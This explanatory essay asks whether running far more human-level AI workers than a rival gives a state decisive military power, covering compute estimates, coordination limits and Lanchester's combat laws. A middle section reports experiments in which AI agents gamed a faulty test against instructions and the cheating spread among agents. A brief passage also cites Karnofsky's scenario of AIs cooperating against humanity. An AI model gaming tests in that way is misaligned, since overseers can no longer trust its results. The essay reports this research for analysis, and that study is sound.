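# Military advantage from fielding human-level AI in very large numbers

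## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Much of an armed force's work happens at desks. Analysts read intercepted messages and satellite images, planners draw up movement schedules, hackers break into networks or guard them, and pilots fly drones from another continent. If AI systems did this work as well as skilled people, a government could enlarge that part of its forces by buying and powering computers, without recruiting or training anyone.

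In the simplest case, two rival states have the same AI system, which is about as good as a skilled human analyst, hacker or drone operator, and neither has anything better. One state can run a hundred thousand copies at once, and the other can run ten million. They start with equal tanks, missiles and soldiers. Would the hundredfold lead in AI labour let the second state win a war it could not otherwise win, or extract concessions through the prospect of war alone?

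In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask more broadly how gaps in AI computing capacity between nations turn into gaps in national power. They narrow this to whether a nation with ten times an adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and they leave the answer open. In their version, the nation with more computing may also end up with smarter AI. The question here holds AI quality equal, so it considers only the advantage that comes from numbers.

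### Human-level AI and the computers that run it

Human-level AI means an AI system that does the remote, computer-based work of a skilled person about as well as that person, and no better. It cannot carry a rifle or repair an engine. An AI worker is one running copy of such a system, counted as one person working at human speed. The research group Epoch AI uses a similar unit, the "digital worker", in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, but counts only the tasks that AI can already perform. It warns that a million digital workers therefore could not take over the jobs of a million employees.

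Developers use computing power mainly to train models and to run them, which is called inference. Inference compute, the computing power available for running trained models, determines how many AI workers a state can have at one time. Counting all the chips in a country overstates inference compute because research and training use a large share. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only about 44% of OpenAI's computing stock went to inference. Pruet and colleagues propose a measure called National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can deliver AI output at a given quality. In the two-state case, quality is the same on both sides, so this measure can be used to compare the sizes of their AI workforces.

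"Human-level" can be a simplifying assumption that keeps quality constant to isolate the effect of numbers. It can also describe a deliberate cap. A government might distrust any system more capable than its own officials, or have signed a treaty against building one, and choose to run more copies of the system it trusts. *Counting AGIs* raises a third possibility, that AI development stalls for a while at around the human level.

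The same essay gives a reason to doubt that equal quality would last. Thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI. A state with millions of AI workers could speed up AI research substantially by assigning a small fraction of them to it, which might turn its lead in numbers into a lead in quality. Unless quality is capped or plateaus, the two-state case may be brief.

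The abilities of AI in late 2026 are also uneven by human standards. Current systems solve mathematical problems that had defeated mathematicians, yet they fail at work that a competent engineer does routinely. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's figures for its own research staff. AI agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) had put agent use in the company's research organisation at 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" for every human workday. That figure measures running time and is not equivalent to three extra researchers per person, because over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.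 A real AI workforce would be far above human standard in some jobs and unfit for others, and would take up a good deal of its supervisors' time.

### More workers, faster workers, better workers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), distinguished three ways in which an intelligence could surpass human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best at tasks that split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

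The two-state case concerns collective superintelligence, or something close to it. Bostrom's definition in *Collective superintelligence* requires the group as a whole to vastly outstrip any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. An intelligence agency does not meet that definition merely by adding staff.

Popular descriptions of AI power tend to combine capability, speed and numbers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with 50 million members, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. This country takes ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. It would be formidable, but we cannot tell from the example how much of its strength would come from having 50 million members.

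Speed can be converted into numbers of workers, up to a point. If *n* copies each work at *s* times human speed, they do *n* × *s* person-days of work in a day. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading AI company will be running about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. They would count as 50 million workers, leaving aside that they are also superintelligent in the forecast. Some conversion like this is necessary because AI systems seldom run at human speed. Epoch AI puts human thought at about 380 words a minute, or roughly eight tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a second. By 2024 one commercial provider was serving a mid-sized model at around 150 tokens a second, about 18 times as fast, although an AI system may need more tokens than a person for the same job.

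A state can also choose between running more AI workers and running faster ones, a tradeoff that Erdil (2025) analyzes in *Inference economics of language models*. A chip must read the model's parameters from memory at every step, however many requests it is handling, so processing many requests together takes less chip time per request. To speed up each request, an operator spreads the model across more chips. Those chips then have to exchange results at every layer of the model, and the resulting delay grows with the number of chips, until adding another makes the model slower. In a simplified version of Erdil's calculation, which ignores limits on network bandwidth, running a large model at its top speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as running it at its most efficient speed. A state that ran its workers at top speed would therefore get about a third as much total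 work from the same hardware.

The conversion between speed and numbers fails when each step of a job depends on the one before, and a tenfold gain in speed is then worth more than a tenfold gain in numbers. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. An intruder exploring an unfamiliar network is often in the same position, because what to try next depends on what the last attempt revealed.

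A different problem is that faster workers still have to wait on the physical world. Suppose a targeting job takes eight hours, two spent thinking and six spent waiting for a satellite to pass overhead. At ten times human speed, the thinking takes twelve minutes, but the job still takes six hours and twelve minutes. More generally, if thinking makes up a fraction *f* of a job, a worker who thinks at *s* times human speed finishes it 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*) times as fast. In this example that is about 1.3 times, and no increase in thinking speed could raise it above about 1.33. A fast worker can do other jobs during the wait, so total output may still rise nearly tenfold, but a commander who needs this one target gets it less than two hours sooner.

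*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces Bostrom's example of a dropped teacup, which shows that faster thinking does not speed up physical events. To a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the fall would seem to last several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of papers and take a nap, but the cup would still take the same time to reach the carpet. Amodei accepts the same limit, noting that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world or for the software it uses.

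### Quantity, quality and deterrence

In military usage, quality is how much one unit, such as an aircraft, an analyst or a hacker, achieves compared with one enemy unit, and quantity is the number of units. A force balance compares what two sides can bring to a fight. The simplest versions only count troops, aircraft and warheads, while better ones adjust for quality, geography, readiness and supply. How much quality is needed to offset smaller numbers depends on the kind of fighting. Under Lanchester's square law, a formula for combat with aimed fire, doubling a force's numbers increases its strength as much as quadrupling its quality.

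AI workers do not fit easily into such a count because most of them destroy nothing directly. An air force that gains a million AI analysts has the same number of aircraft as before, but it may choose better targets for each one. Increasing the quantity of AI workers can therefore improve the quality of weapons, so a rule about numbers of tanks does not necessarily apply to numbers of analysts.

Deterrence means discouraging an attack before it happens. In the traditional account given by *Beyond deterrence* (2023), the deterring side persuades a would-be aggressor that the costs and risks of acting "outweigh its benefits". *An introduction to deterrence by denial* (Rushby, 2025) recounts that the political scientist Glenn Snyder divided deterrence into two kinds in 1960. Deterrence by denial makes an attack likely to fail, as when a defender has enough anti-ship missiles to sink an invasion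 fleet. Deterrence by punishment leaves the attack possible but threatens unacceptable retaliation. The usual example is a nuclear strike on the attacker's cities. To defeat deterrence by denial, a state with a larger AI workforce would have to make its invasion likely to succeed. To defeat deterrence by punishment, it would have to prevent or blunt the retaliation, which is probably harder.

Large numbers can also help the defender. Rushby describes a proposal by Maximilian Bremer and Kelly Grieco that the US Air Force stop trying to dominate the air and instead use large numbers of smaller, cheaper weapons to deny China control of it.

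Several strategists in Rushby's survey warn against judging deterrence by the balance of forces. John Mearsheimer disputed the claim that conventional deterrence depends largely on the numerical balance, and Michael Mazarr treats deterrence above all as an effort to shape what a potential aggressor thinks. This matters more than usual for AI workers, because a rival can count ships in harbour by satellite but cannot easily count running copies inside a data centre. Pruet and colleagues note that advances made there may be essentially impossible for an adversary to see. An unseen workforce might therefore help win a war without helping to deter one or to coerce the other side.

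### The argument in five premises

The case for a decisive advantage from numbers alone rests on five claims:

1. Computing power can supply a state with millions of AI workers.
2. Their work converts into military output, such as targets found, networks breached, drones flown and weapons built.
3. That output keeps growing as the number of workers grows.
4. The rival can neither match the numbers nor counter them in time.
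5. The resulting gap is large enough to defeat deterrence.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and each can fail while the others hold. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Whether the premises hold may also depend on the kind of conflict, such as hacking or a tank battle.

The first premise looks the safest if one accepts Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it. But a country's general staff can't use chips that are running services for shoppers and office workers until someone reassigns them. Pruet and colleagues suggest also measuring this delay, which they call Compute Mobilization Latency. A state with fewer chips under closer military control might field more AI workers in the first week of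 a crisis than a state with more chips.

On the second premise, the same paper roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Output on that scale had not yet changed the foundations of national power. The reason may be that the models were not good enough, or that nobody had worked out how to use them. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military in this position to a guest at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut", and blamed slow assimilation.

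The history of science gives some reason to doubt the third. A participant in the *Superintelligence 5* discussion used four lists of important advances to calculate that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists grew by about as much, so total output on that measure stayed flat. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and one doubted that cutting science back to its size in the 1700s would leave progress unchanged. These are forum comments, and the result depends heavily on which advances the lists include. But whatever the explanation, a large increase in skilled workers did not bring a proportional increase in major results.

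The fourth premise depends on how much time a rival has to respond. If it sees the gap opening, it can buy chips, put its own AI workers on defence, or strike first. Pruet and colleagues argue that if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the weaker side has little reason to attack, because it would lose and can tolerate waiting. An abrupt jump in capability gives it a stronger motive. If both sides' AIs are equally good, gains from numbers should usually be gradual, which leaves the rival more time to respond. The exception is when a defence can handle a thousand simultaneous intrusions but collapses at ten thousand.

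As for the fifth, nuclear strategists argued about whether numbers matter long before the question arose for AI workers. Air & Space Forces Association's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) disapprovingly describes the theory of "minimum deterrence", which held that if the United States could devastate the Soviet Union with 500 hydrogen bombs, it mattered little whether the Soviets could hit back with 5,000. If the theory is right, a tenfold lead in warheads gives almost no advantage, and a hundredfold lead in AI analysts would matter much only if it stopped most of the 500 bombs from arriving, which the extra warheads could not do.

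## How many AI workers a state could field

The number of AI workers a state can run at once comes from a short formula:

workers = chips available × output per chip ÷ output one worker needs

Output here means tokens per day. The arithmetic is trivial, but estimates of the last term differ by a factor of more than thirty.

Epoch AI applied the formula to OpenAI in October 2025. It inferred from press reports that the company was using the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, to run its models. It estimated their daily output in two ways. Dividing the available computing power by the amount GPT-5 needs per token gave 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. Multiplying four billion daily ChatGPT messages by 4,000 tokens each, and adding a quarter for use by other companies' software, gave about 20 trillion. Epoch AI settled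 on 19 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 40 million per chip.

The number of tokens an AI needs to do one worker's job is hard to estimate. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person one hour, so a full day's work could take it as many as 8 million. Epoch AI combined these approaches and estimated about 7 million AI workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The middle estimate implies about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day.

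For the United States, the same method starts from Pruet and colleagues' estimate that the country had more than five million AI chips in February 2026. The base case assumes that each chip performs like an H100, that 44% of the chips run inference, as at OpenAI, and that Epoch AI's middle estimates hold for the other inputs. Under these assumptions, 2.2 million chips produce 88 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 33 million AI workers. The table shows how much this result changes under other assumptions.

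| Change to the base case | AI workers |
|---|---|
| None | 33 million |
| All five million chips run inference | 74 million |
| Each chip produces 10 million tokens a day | 8 million |
| A worker needs 240,000 tokens a day | 370 million |
| A worker needs 8 million tokens a day | 11 million |
| The armed forces get 5% of the inference chips | 1.6 million |
| The armed forces get 5%, and a worker needs 8 million tokens | 550,000 |

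The base case probably undercounts the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*, the world had 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, and these made up about 40% of all AI computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States. These figures imply that the United States has the equivalent of about six million of the newer chips. Each is more than twice as powerful as an H100, so the headcount should be two or three times higher than in the base case.

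A more serious doubt is that these estimates may be too high. They use token counts from GPT-5, which could not do most people's jobs, and its successors still fall short. In a November 2026 test listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, researchers gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. A model that did might need far more computation. At the speed of human thought, GPT-5 performs roughly one to five trillion operations a second, while Epoch AI's figure for the human brain is 10<sup>15</sup>, hundreds of times as many. If human-level AI needed as much computation as the brain, OpenAI's chips would have supported only about 100,000 workers, and the American chips in the base case about half a million.

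### How fast the numbers are growing

All three terms of the formula are changing quickly. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Output per chip is rising too. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power delivered about 1.8 times as much as a year earlier.

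The cost of a worker may be falling fastest of all. A September 2026 study summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If governments capped AI at human level and running costs fell roughly as fast as prices, the same chips could run many more copies each year. A state with ten times as many chips as its rival, but software a year behind, might then field fewer workers.

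In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so they used projected memory shipments to work out how many chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run. They estimated that the hardware could run between 33 million and 171 million agents using the best current models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, so these agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents using a cheaper model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

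These are world totals, and they assume every chip runs agents. They also count hours worked, so they are a poor measure of how much agents get done. Still, they allow a rough comparison between countries. Bogaart and colleagues estimate China's share of computing power since 2022 at about 10%. If the split holds, the United States could run the equivalent of 100 million to 500 million full-time workers on the new hardware, and China 14 million to 70 million. Even if each government obtained only a tenth of its country's capacity, both would have workforces in the millions.

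The first premise therefore looks sound for either country, unless human-level AI needs much more computing power to run than today's models. A hundredfold lead of one over the other looks unlikely, because the gap in hardware is only about sevenfold, or about twenty months of growth at 3.3-fold a year. A hundredfold lead is easier to imagine over a smaller state with few chips of its own.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

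Holden Karnofsky reached a similarly large number in 2022 without counting chips. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he supposed that a developer had just trained the first AI that could do anything a remote worker could. Training takes much more computing power than running one copy, so the developer could use the training hardware to run a very large number of copies.

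Karnofsky took his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of advanced AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train the system and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run it. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The hardware used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

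Karnofsky's example assumed that such AI would arrive around 2036, after training runs had become much larger than today's. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a two-thousandth of his figure. At the computation he allowed per worker, that much computing would support about 160,000 workers for a year. But running GPT-5 at human speed takes between a hundredth and a twentieth of that allowance, which would raise the total to between 3 million and 20 million.

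Karnofsky's Cold Takes post is about AI systems that turn on humanity, and one step of its argument changes when the calculation is applied to two states. In the post, AIs everywhere cooperate with one another, including those people are trying to use for their own defence. Karnofsky considered the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so a balance of power would keep any one actor in check. He replied that this would not help if the AIs were all on the same side, because the outcome would depend on the number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

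The objection applies again between states, because their AIs are on opposite sides. A state with three hundred million AI workers is in a very different position when its rival has just as many than when its rival has only a human army. The advantage depends on the ratio between the two workforces, and his calculation gives only the size of one. It supports the premise that a state could have millions of AI workers, but it does not show that the state would have many more than its rival.

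In a similar calculation in 2026, Amodei wrote that he expects the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he says matches projected cluster sizes for about 2027. On tasks where faster work can make up for fewer workers, one million instances at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people, and three million at a hundred times human speed would do the work of 300 million. These figures help estimate how many instances the hardware might run, but they are for instances far above human level.

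### From chips to a mobilised workforce

National Inference Compute, the measure that Pruet and colleagues propose, corresponds to the numerator of the headcount formula. It counts only output that a country can sustain, not a burst lasting an afternoon. Two countries' totals are comparable only if their tokens come from equally capable models. Li and Bye's figures show that the same chips could run 33 million agents or 1.9 billion, depending on the model.

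The measure includes output that a military could not use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Under the base-case assumptions, those chips could run about 11 million AI workers, but OpenAI was using them to train models and serve customers. Ownership is also scattered. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so a government that took over all three companies' machines would still leave most of it to other users.

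Compute Mobilization Latency is the delay before a government can put such machines to national use. Before then, depending on the country, officials might have to negotiate contracts or issue legal orders, get security clearances for the data centre's staff, and separate secret data from everything else on the machines. They would also need to connect the AI workers to military networks and assign them work. The businesses that had been using the chips, probably including some arms manufacturers, would lose access to them.

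Suppose one state has chips for 10 million AI workers but can use only 1% of them on the first day of a war, and needs three months to redirect the rest. Its rival has chips for 1 million and already runs half of them for its armed forces. For those three months, the rival may have 500,000 AI workers against the first state's 100,000. This is why Pruet and colleagues warn that a great advantage in decentralised computing may help little in a crisis. If the war lasts years, the state with more chips should gain the advantage, provided the data centres survive.

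Mobilisation could also close the gap between the United States and China. Even with seven times as many chips as China, the United States would lose its numerical lead if it put 5% of its computing into military work and China put in 36% of its own. Which government could sustain such a share for longer depends partly on politics.

### Why a million copies are worth less than a million people

A million copies of one model are less varied than a million people, who differ in what they have read, whom they trust and which mistakes they tend to make. The copies start with the same training and therefore tend to share its blind spots. If a pattern of camouflage fools one copy, it will probably fool most of the others.

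Statistics offers a way to measure the loss. Suppose a commander asks *n* analysts how many missiles a depot holds and averages their answers. If their errors are independent, the average becomes steadily more accurate as *n* grows. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of *ρ*, the average is only as good as that of a smaller number of independent analysts:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

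If the copies' errors have a correlation *ρ* of 0.1, a hundred copies are equivalent to about nine independent analysts, and a million copies to about ten. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. A thousand people whose errors had a correlation of only 0.01 would be equivalent to about 91 independent analysts, so they would do better on this question than the million copies. These correlations are invented for illustration, and human analysts trained in the same doctrine also share many errors.

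The formula applies when many workers judge the same thing. If a million copies each read a different intercepted message, the agency still gets a million messages read, but correlation affects which ones they misread. Independent analysts with a 1% error rate would make about 10,000 mistakes scattered across the collection. Copies with the same error rate might make theirs on a single kind of message, perhaps the kind an enemy has learned to disguise. A state could reduce this risk by running several different models, though some might be less capable.

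AI workers that read one another's output can pick up one another's bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code designed to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

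Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Cheating spread even when the cheats were rejected. An AI reviewer that checked the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats in the record also cheated.

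Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

An AI intelligence staff would have a similar shared record in its files. If one copy identifies a launcher from thin evidence and an automated check passes the report, other copies may learn that thin evidence is enough. Their errors would then become more correlated, even if they started out fairly independent. This is an extrapolation, because every task in the study was a programming problem with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

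The study also suggests some ways to reduce cheating. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and 2 after a second. Using fresh agents also helped. Agents that stayed in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem 70% of the time. Fresh agents given only a predecessor's notes did so 39% of the time, close to the 32% for agents whose first problem came with an empty record. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

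Coordination would still be difficult even if every copy were honest. A million workers form about 500 billion pairs, so they cannot all consult one another. If each supervisor handled ten subordinates, a million workers would need about 111,000 supervisors in six layers, and information could be lost at every layer. AI supervisors would make the hierarchy cheap to staff, but someone would still have to divide the work well and combine the results. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report, summarised by Epoch AI, that this could limit progress in AI research even with millions of virtual researchers. The limit is severe when part of a job cannot be divided. If one planner has to do 1% of the work on a campaign plan in sequence, adding planners can make the whole plan at most a hundred times faster to finish.

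### Work that suits massed agents

Shared blind spots do less harm when a computer can check the work. Suppose a state runs 10,000 AI workers for 100 hours to prove a mathematical conjecture. Together they work a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person. Thousands of them can fail, even in the same way, as long as one attempt produces a proof that passes a proof checker. The effort is wasted only if every copy overlooks the methods that work.

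The check on agents' work also has to be sound. In Vaid's experiments it was faulty, and agents copied the work that exploited it. Military jobs vary a great deal in how easily results can be checked. A hacker usually finds out within seconds whether a stolen password works, while an analyst who judges that an enemy is bluffing may not learn the answer until the war has started.

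## How Lanchester's laws trade numbers against quality

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published two simple models of how opposing forces wear each other down. He meant them to describe aerial combat and tested them on Nelson's tactics at Trafalgar, according to *Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005). Analysts still use versions of his equations to estimate losses. The equations also give an exact number of ordinary units needed to beat a smaller number of better ones. The two models give very different numbers, so it matters a good deal which one suits the fight.

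### Aimed fire and the square law

Imagine a battle between *A* units on one side and *B* units on the other. Each A unit destroys *a* enemy units a minute, and each B unit destroys *b*. Everyone can see and hit everyone else, and a shooter who destroys one target moves straight to the next. Each side's losses then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

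Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves d*A*/d*B* = *bB*/*aA*, or *aA* d*A* = *bB* d*B*. Integrating both sides gives Lanchester's square law:

*aA*² − *bB*² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so A can never fall to zero while B still has units, and A wins. Each side's fighting strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

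A larger force inflicts more damage and can also absorb more. If a force doubles in size, the enemy loses units twice as fast. The enemy's fire still destroys the same number of units a minute, but those losses are now half as large a share of the force. Doubling the quality of each unit's fire also makes the enemy lose units twice as fast, but it doesn't reduce the share of the force that the enemy's fire destroys.

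### Duels, unaimed fire and the linear law

Lanchester's other model fits hand-to-hand fighting, in which each soldier faces one opponent and the rest wait behind. It also fits artillery that fires blindly into an area where the enemy is known to be. The number of hits then depends on how many guns are firing and on how many targets the area contains, so losses on both sides are proportional to *A* × *B*:

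d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

Here *a* and *b* measure how quickly one unit destroys each target present. Dividing as before gives d*A*/d*B* = *b*/*a*, which leads to the linear law:

*aA* − *bB* = constant

Under unaimed fire, doubling a force still doubles its fire. But with twice as many units in the same area, twice as many enemy shells hit something, so the force gains no endurance. Its fighting strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers, not by their square. MacKay notes that an army under unaimed fire can protect itself by spreading out, because fewer of the shells then hit anything.

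### Three hundred good aircraft against 950 plain ones

Suppose one air force has 300 aircraft, each nine times as good as an enemy aircraft, and the other has 950. Under Lanchester's linear law the smaller force wins, but under his square law the larger one does.

| | Strength of the 300 | Strength of the 950 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square law | 9 × 300² = 810,000 | 950² = 902,500 | The 950 win with about 304 left |
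| Linear law | 9 × 300 = 2,700 | 950 | The 300 win with about 194 left |

The number of survivors on the winning side is calculated from the difference in strength between the two sides. Under the square law, the difference is 92,500, and its square root gives about 304 surviving aircraft. Under the linear law, the difference is 1,750, which is equivalent to about 194 of the better aircraft.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, advise the US military to look for ways of using AI that exploit mass, along with deception, mission command and cyber resilience. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the advice on mass with an example from RAND. In 1945 Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter,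 was roughly nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers, so three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel the jet's advantage. The RAND researchers suggest that a ninefold edge is probably about as large as any side can get over a sophisticated rival.

The threefold figure is calculated from the square law, so the Me 262 illustrates the law without testing it. Under the square law, the number of enemies a side shoots down for each aircraft it loses is *aA*/*bB*, which depends on the odds as well as on quality. The 300 good aircraft, each nine times as lethal as one of the 950 enemy aircraft, would start by shooting down about 2.8 enemies for each loss. If they shot down nine for each loss while outnumbered 950 to 300, each would have to be 28.5 times as lethal as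 an enemy aircraft, and they would win with about 242 left. If they kept shooting down nine for each loss whatever the odds, the linear law would apply instead.

A small change in numbers can reverse the result, although ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". With 900 plain aircraft, the two sides wipe each other out, and with 850, the better aircraft win and have about 99 left. The larger force also has to arrive together. If the 950 plain aircraft come in two waves of 475, the 300 better aircraft destroy the first wave and have about 255 left, then destroy the second and have about 200 left. MacKay shows that splitting a force into *N* equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by *N*.

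Adding even unarmed aircraft could change which side wins. In MacKay's version of the law for mixed forces, a force's strength is the average quality of its units times the square of their total number. Adding 35 decoys to the 300 good aircraft would lower their average quality slightly but raise their strength to 904,500, just enough to beat the 950. This assumes the enemy cannot tell the decoys from the real aircraft and wastes fire on the decoys.

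### What a cheaper aircraft buys

Governments buy aircraft within a budget, so a lower price allows a larger fleet. ScienceBlog reports RAND's estimate that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the price of 100 J-20s, a state could buy 470 robotic fighters. To match them, each J-20 would have to be about 22 (4.7²) times as good as a robotic fighter under the square law, but only 4.7 times as good under the linear law.

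If a ninefold edge in quality is about the limit, buyers should reach opposite conclusions under the two laws. Under the square law, three robotic fighters cancel one J-20 and cost about 64% as much. Under the linear law it takes nine, which cost about 1.9 times as much as the J-20. The price gap matters as much as the choice of law. If each robotic fighter cost half as much as a J-20, cancelling a ninefold edge would cost 1.5 times as much as the J-20 even under the square law. The RAND researchers think that before AI, the side that relied on mass usually had to outspend its opponent.

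The price gap also makes heavy losses easier to bear. In the square-law battle, the side with 950 aircraft loses 646 of them to destroy the other side's 300. At RAND's prices, those 646 would cost less than half as much as the 300.

This argument holds even if the AI pilot is only as skilled as an ordinary human one, because the savings come from leaving out the cockpit, ejection seat, life support and years of pilot training. The AI must either run on a computer small enough to fit in the aircraft or be able to fly it over a reliable link.

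Some estimates put the price gap higher. Former US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall expected a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, an uncrewed jet, to cost $25 million to $30 million. CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* puts this at roughly a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter. At that ratio, the crewed fighter would have to be 100 times as good to break even under the square law and 10 times as good under the linear law.

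Such comparisons cover only the price of the aircraft. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* warns that unit costs leave out development and upkeep, and cites a 2023 estimate of $1.58 trillion for sustaining the F-35 over its lifetime. Including upkeep might favour either the larger or the smaller fleet. The RAND researchers expect that air forces could store robotic aircraft for years with only occasional tests, as they do with missiles. In a war, though, 470 aircraft would probably need more launch sites, fuel and repair crews than 100.

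### Missiles that arrive in pulses

Lanchester's equations treat fire as a steady stream, which suits guns better than anti-ship missiles. A warship fires a small number of missiles at once, each of which can do great damage, and the target can shoot some of them down. In 1995 Wayne Hughes of the US Naval Postgraduate School published a set of salvo equations for this kind of fight. If each B ship fires *β* accurate missiles, each A ship intercepts *y* of them, and it takes *w* hits to disable an A ship, then one exchange costs A:

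ships lost = (*βB* − *yA*) ÷ *w*

The same formula with the roles reversed gives B's losses. A fleet that can intercept every missile loses no ships, and no fleet can lose more ships than it has.

To see how this differs from the square law, suppose each ship fires four accurate missiles, intercepts three, and is disabled by two hits. When two fleets of ten ships meet, each fires 40 missiles and intercepts 30 of the other's. The remaining ten hit, disabling five ships on each side.

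If fifteen ships meet ten, the larger fleet fires 60 missiles. The smaller fleet intercepts 30, and the other 30 are more than enough to disable all ten of its ships. The smaller fleet fires 40 missiles, but the larger can intercept up to 45, so all fifteen of its ships survive undamaged. The square law would have left about eleven. A moderate lead in numbers brings total victory when only the smaller side's defences are overwhelmed.

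Firing first can also decide the battle. If two fleets have ten ships each, the one that finds the other and fires first disables five ships. The five survivors can fire only 20 missiles, and the first fleet can intercept all of them. Even the fleet of fifteen would lose every ship if the fleet of ten caught it with its defences switched off. AI analysts who located the enemy an hour sooner might therefore help a fleet as much as several extra warships.

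### What the equations leave out

The square law assumes that every unit is within range of every enemy and knows which enemies are still fighting. It also assumes that each side's effectiveness stays constant and that neither side brings up reinforcements, uses terrain for cover, has better tactics or retreats.

Commanders who face a larger force try to break these conditions. In MacKay's example, tanks spread out and hide at the edge of a wood. Their crews can aim at the attackers, who can only fire into the trees. The attackers' losses then follow the equation for aimed fire, d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*, while the defenders' follow the one for unaimed fire, d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*. Dividing and integrating as before shows that ½*aA*² − *bB* stays constant.

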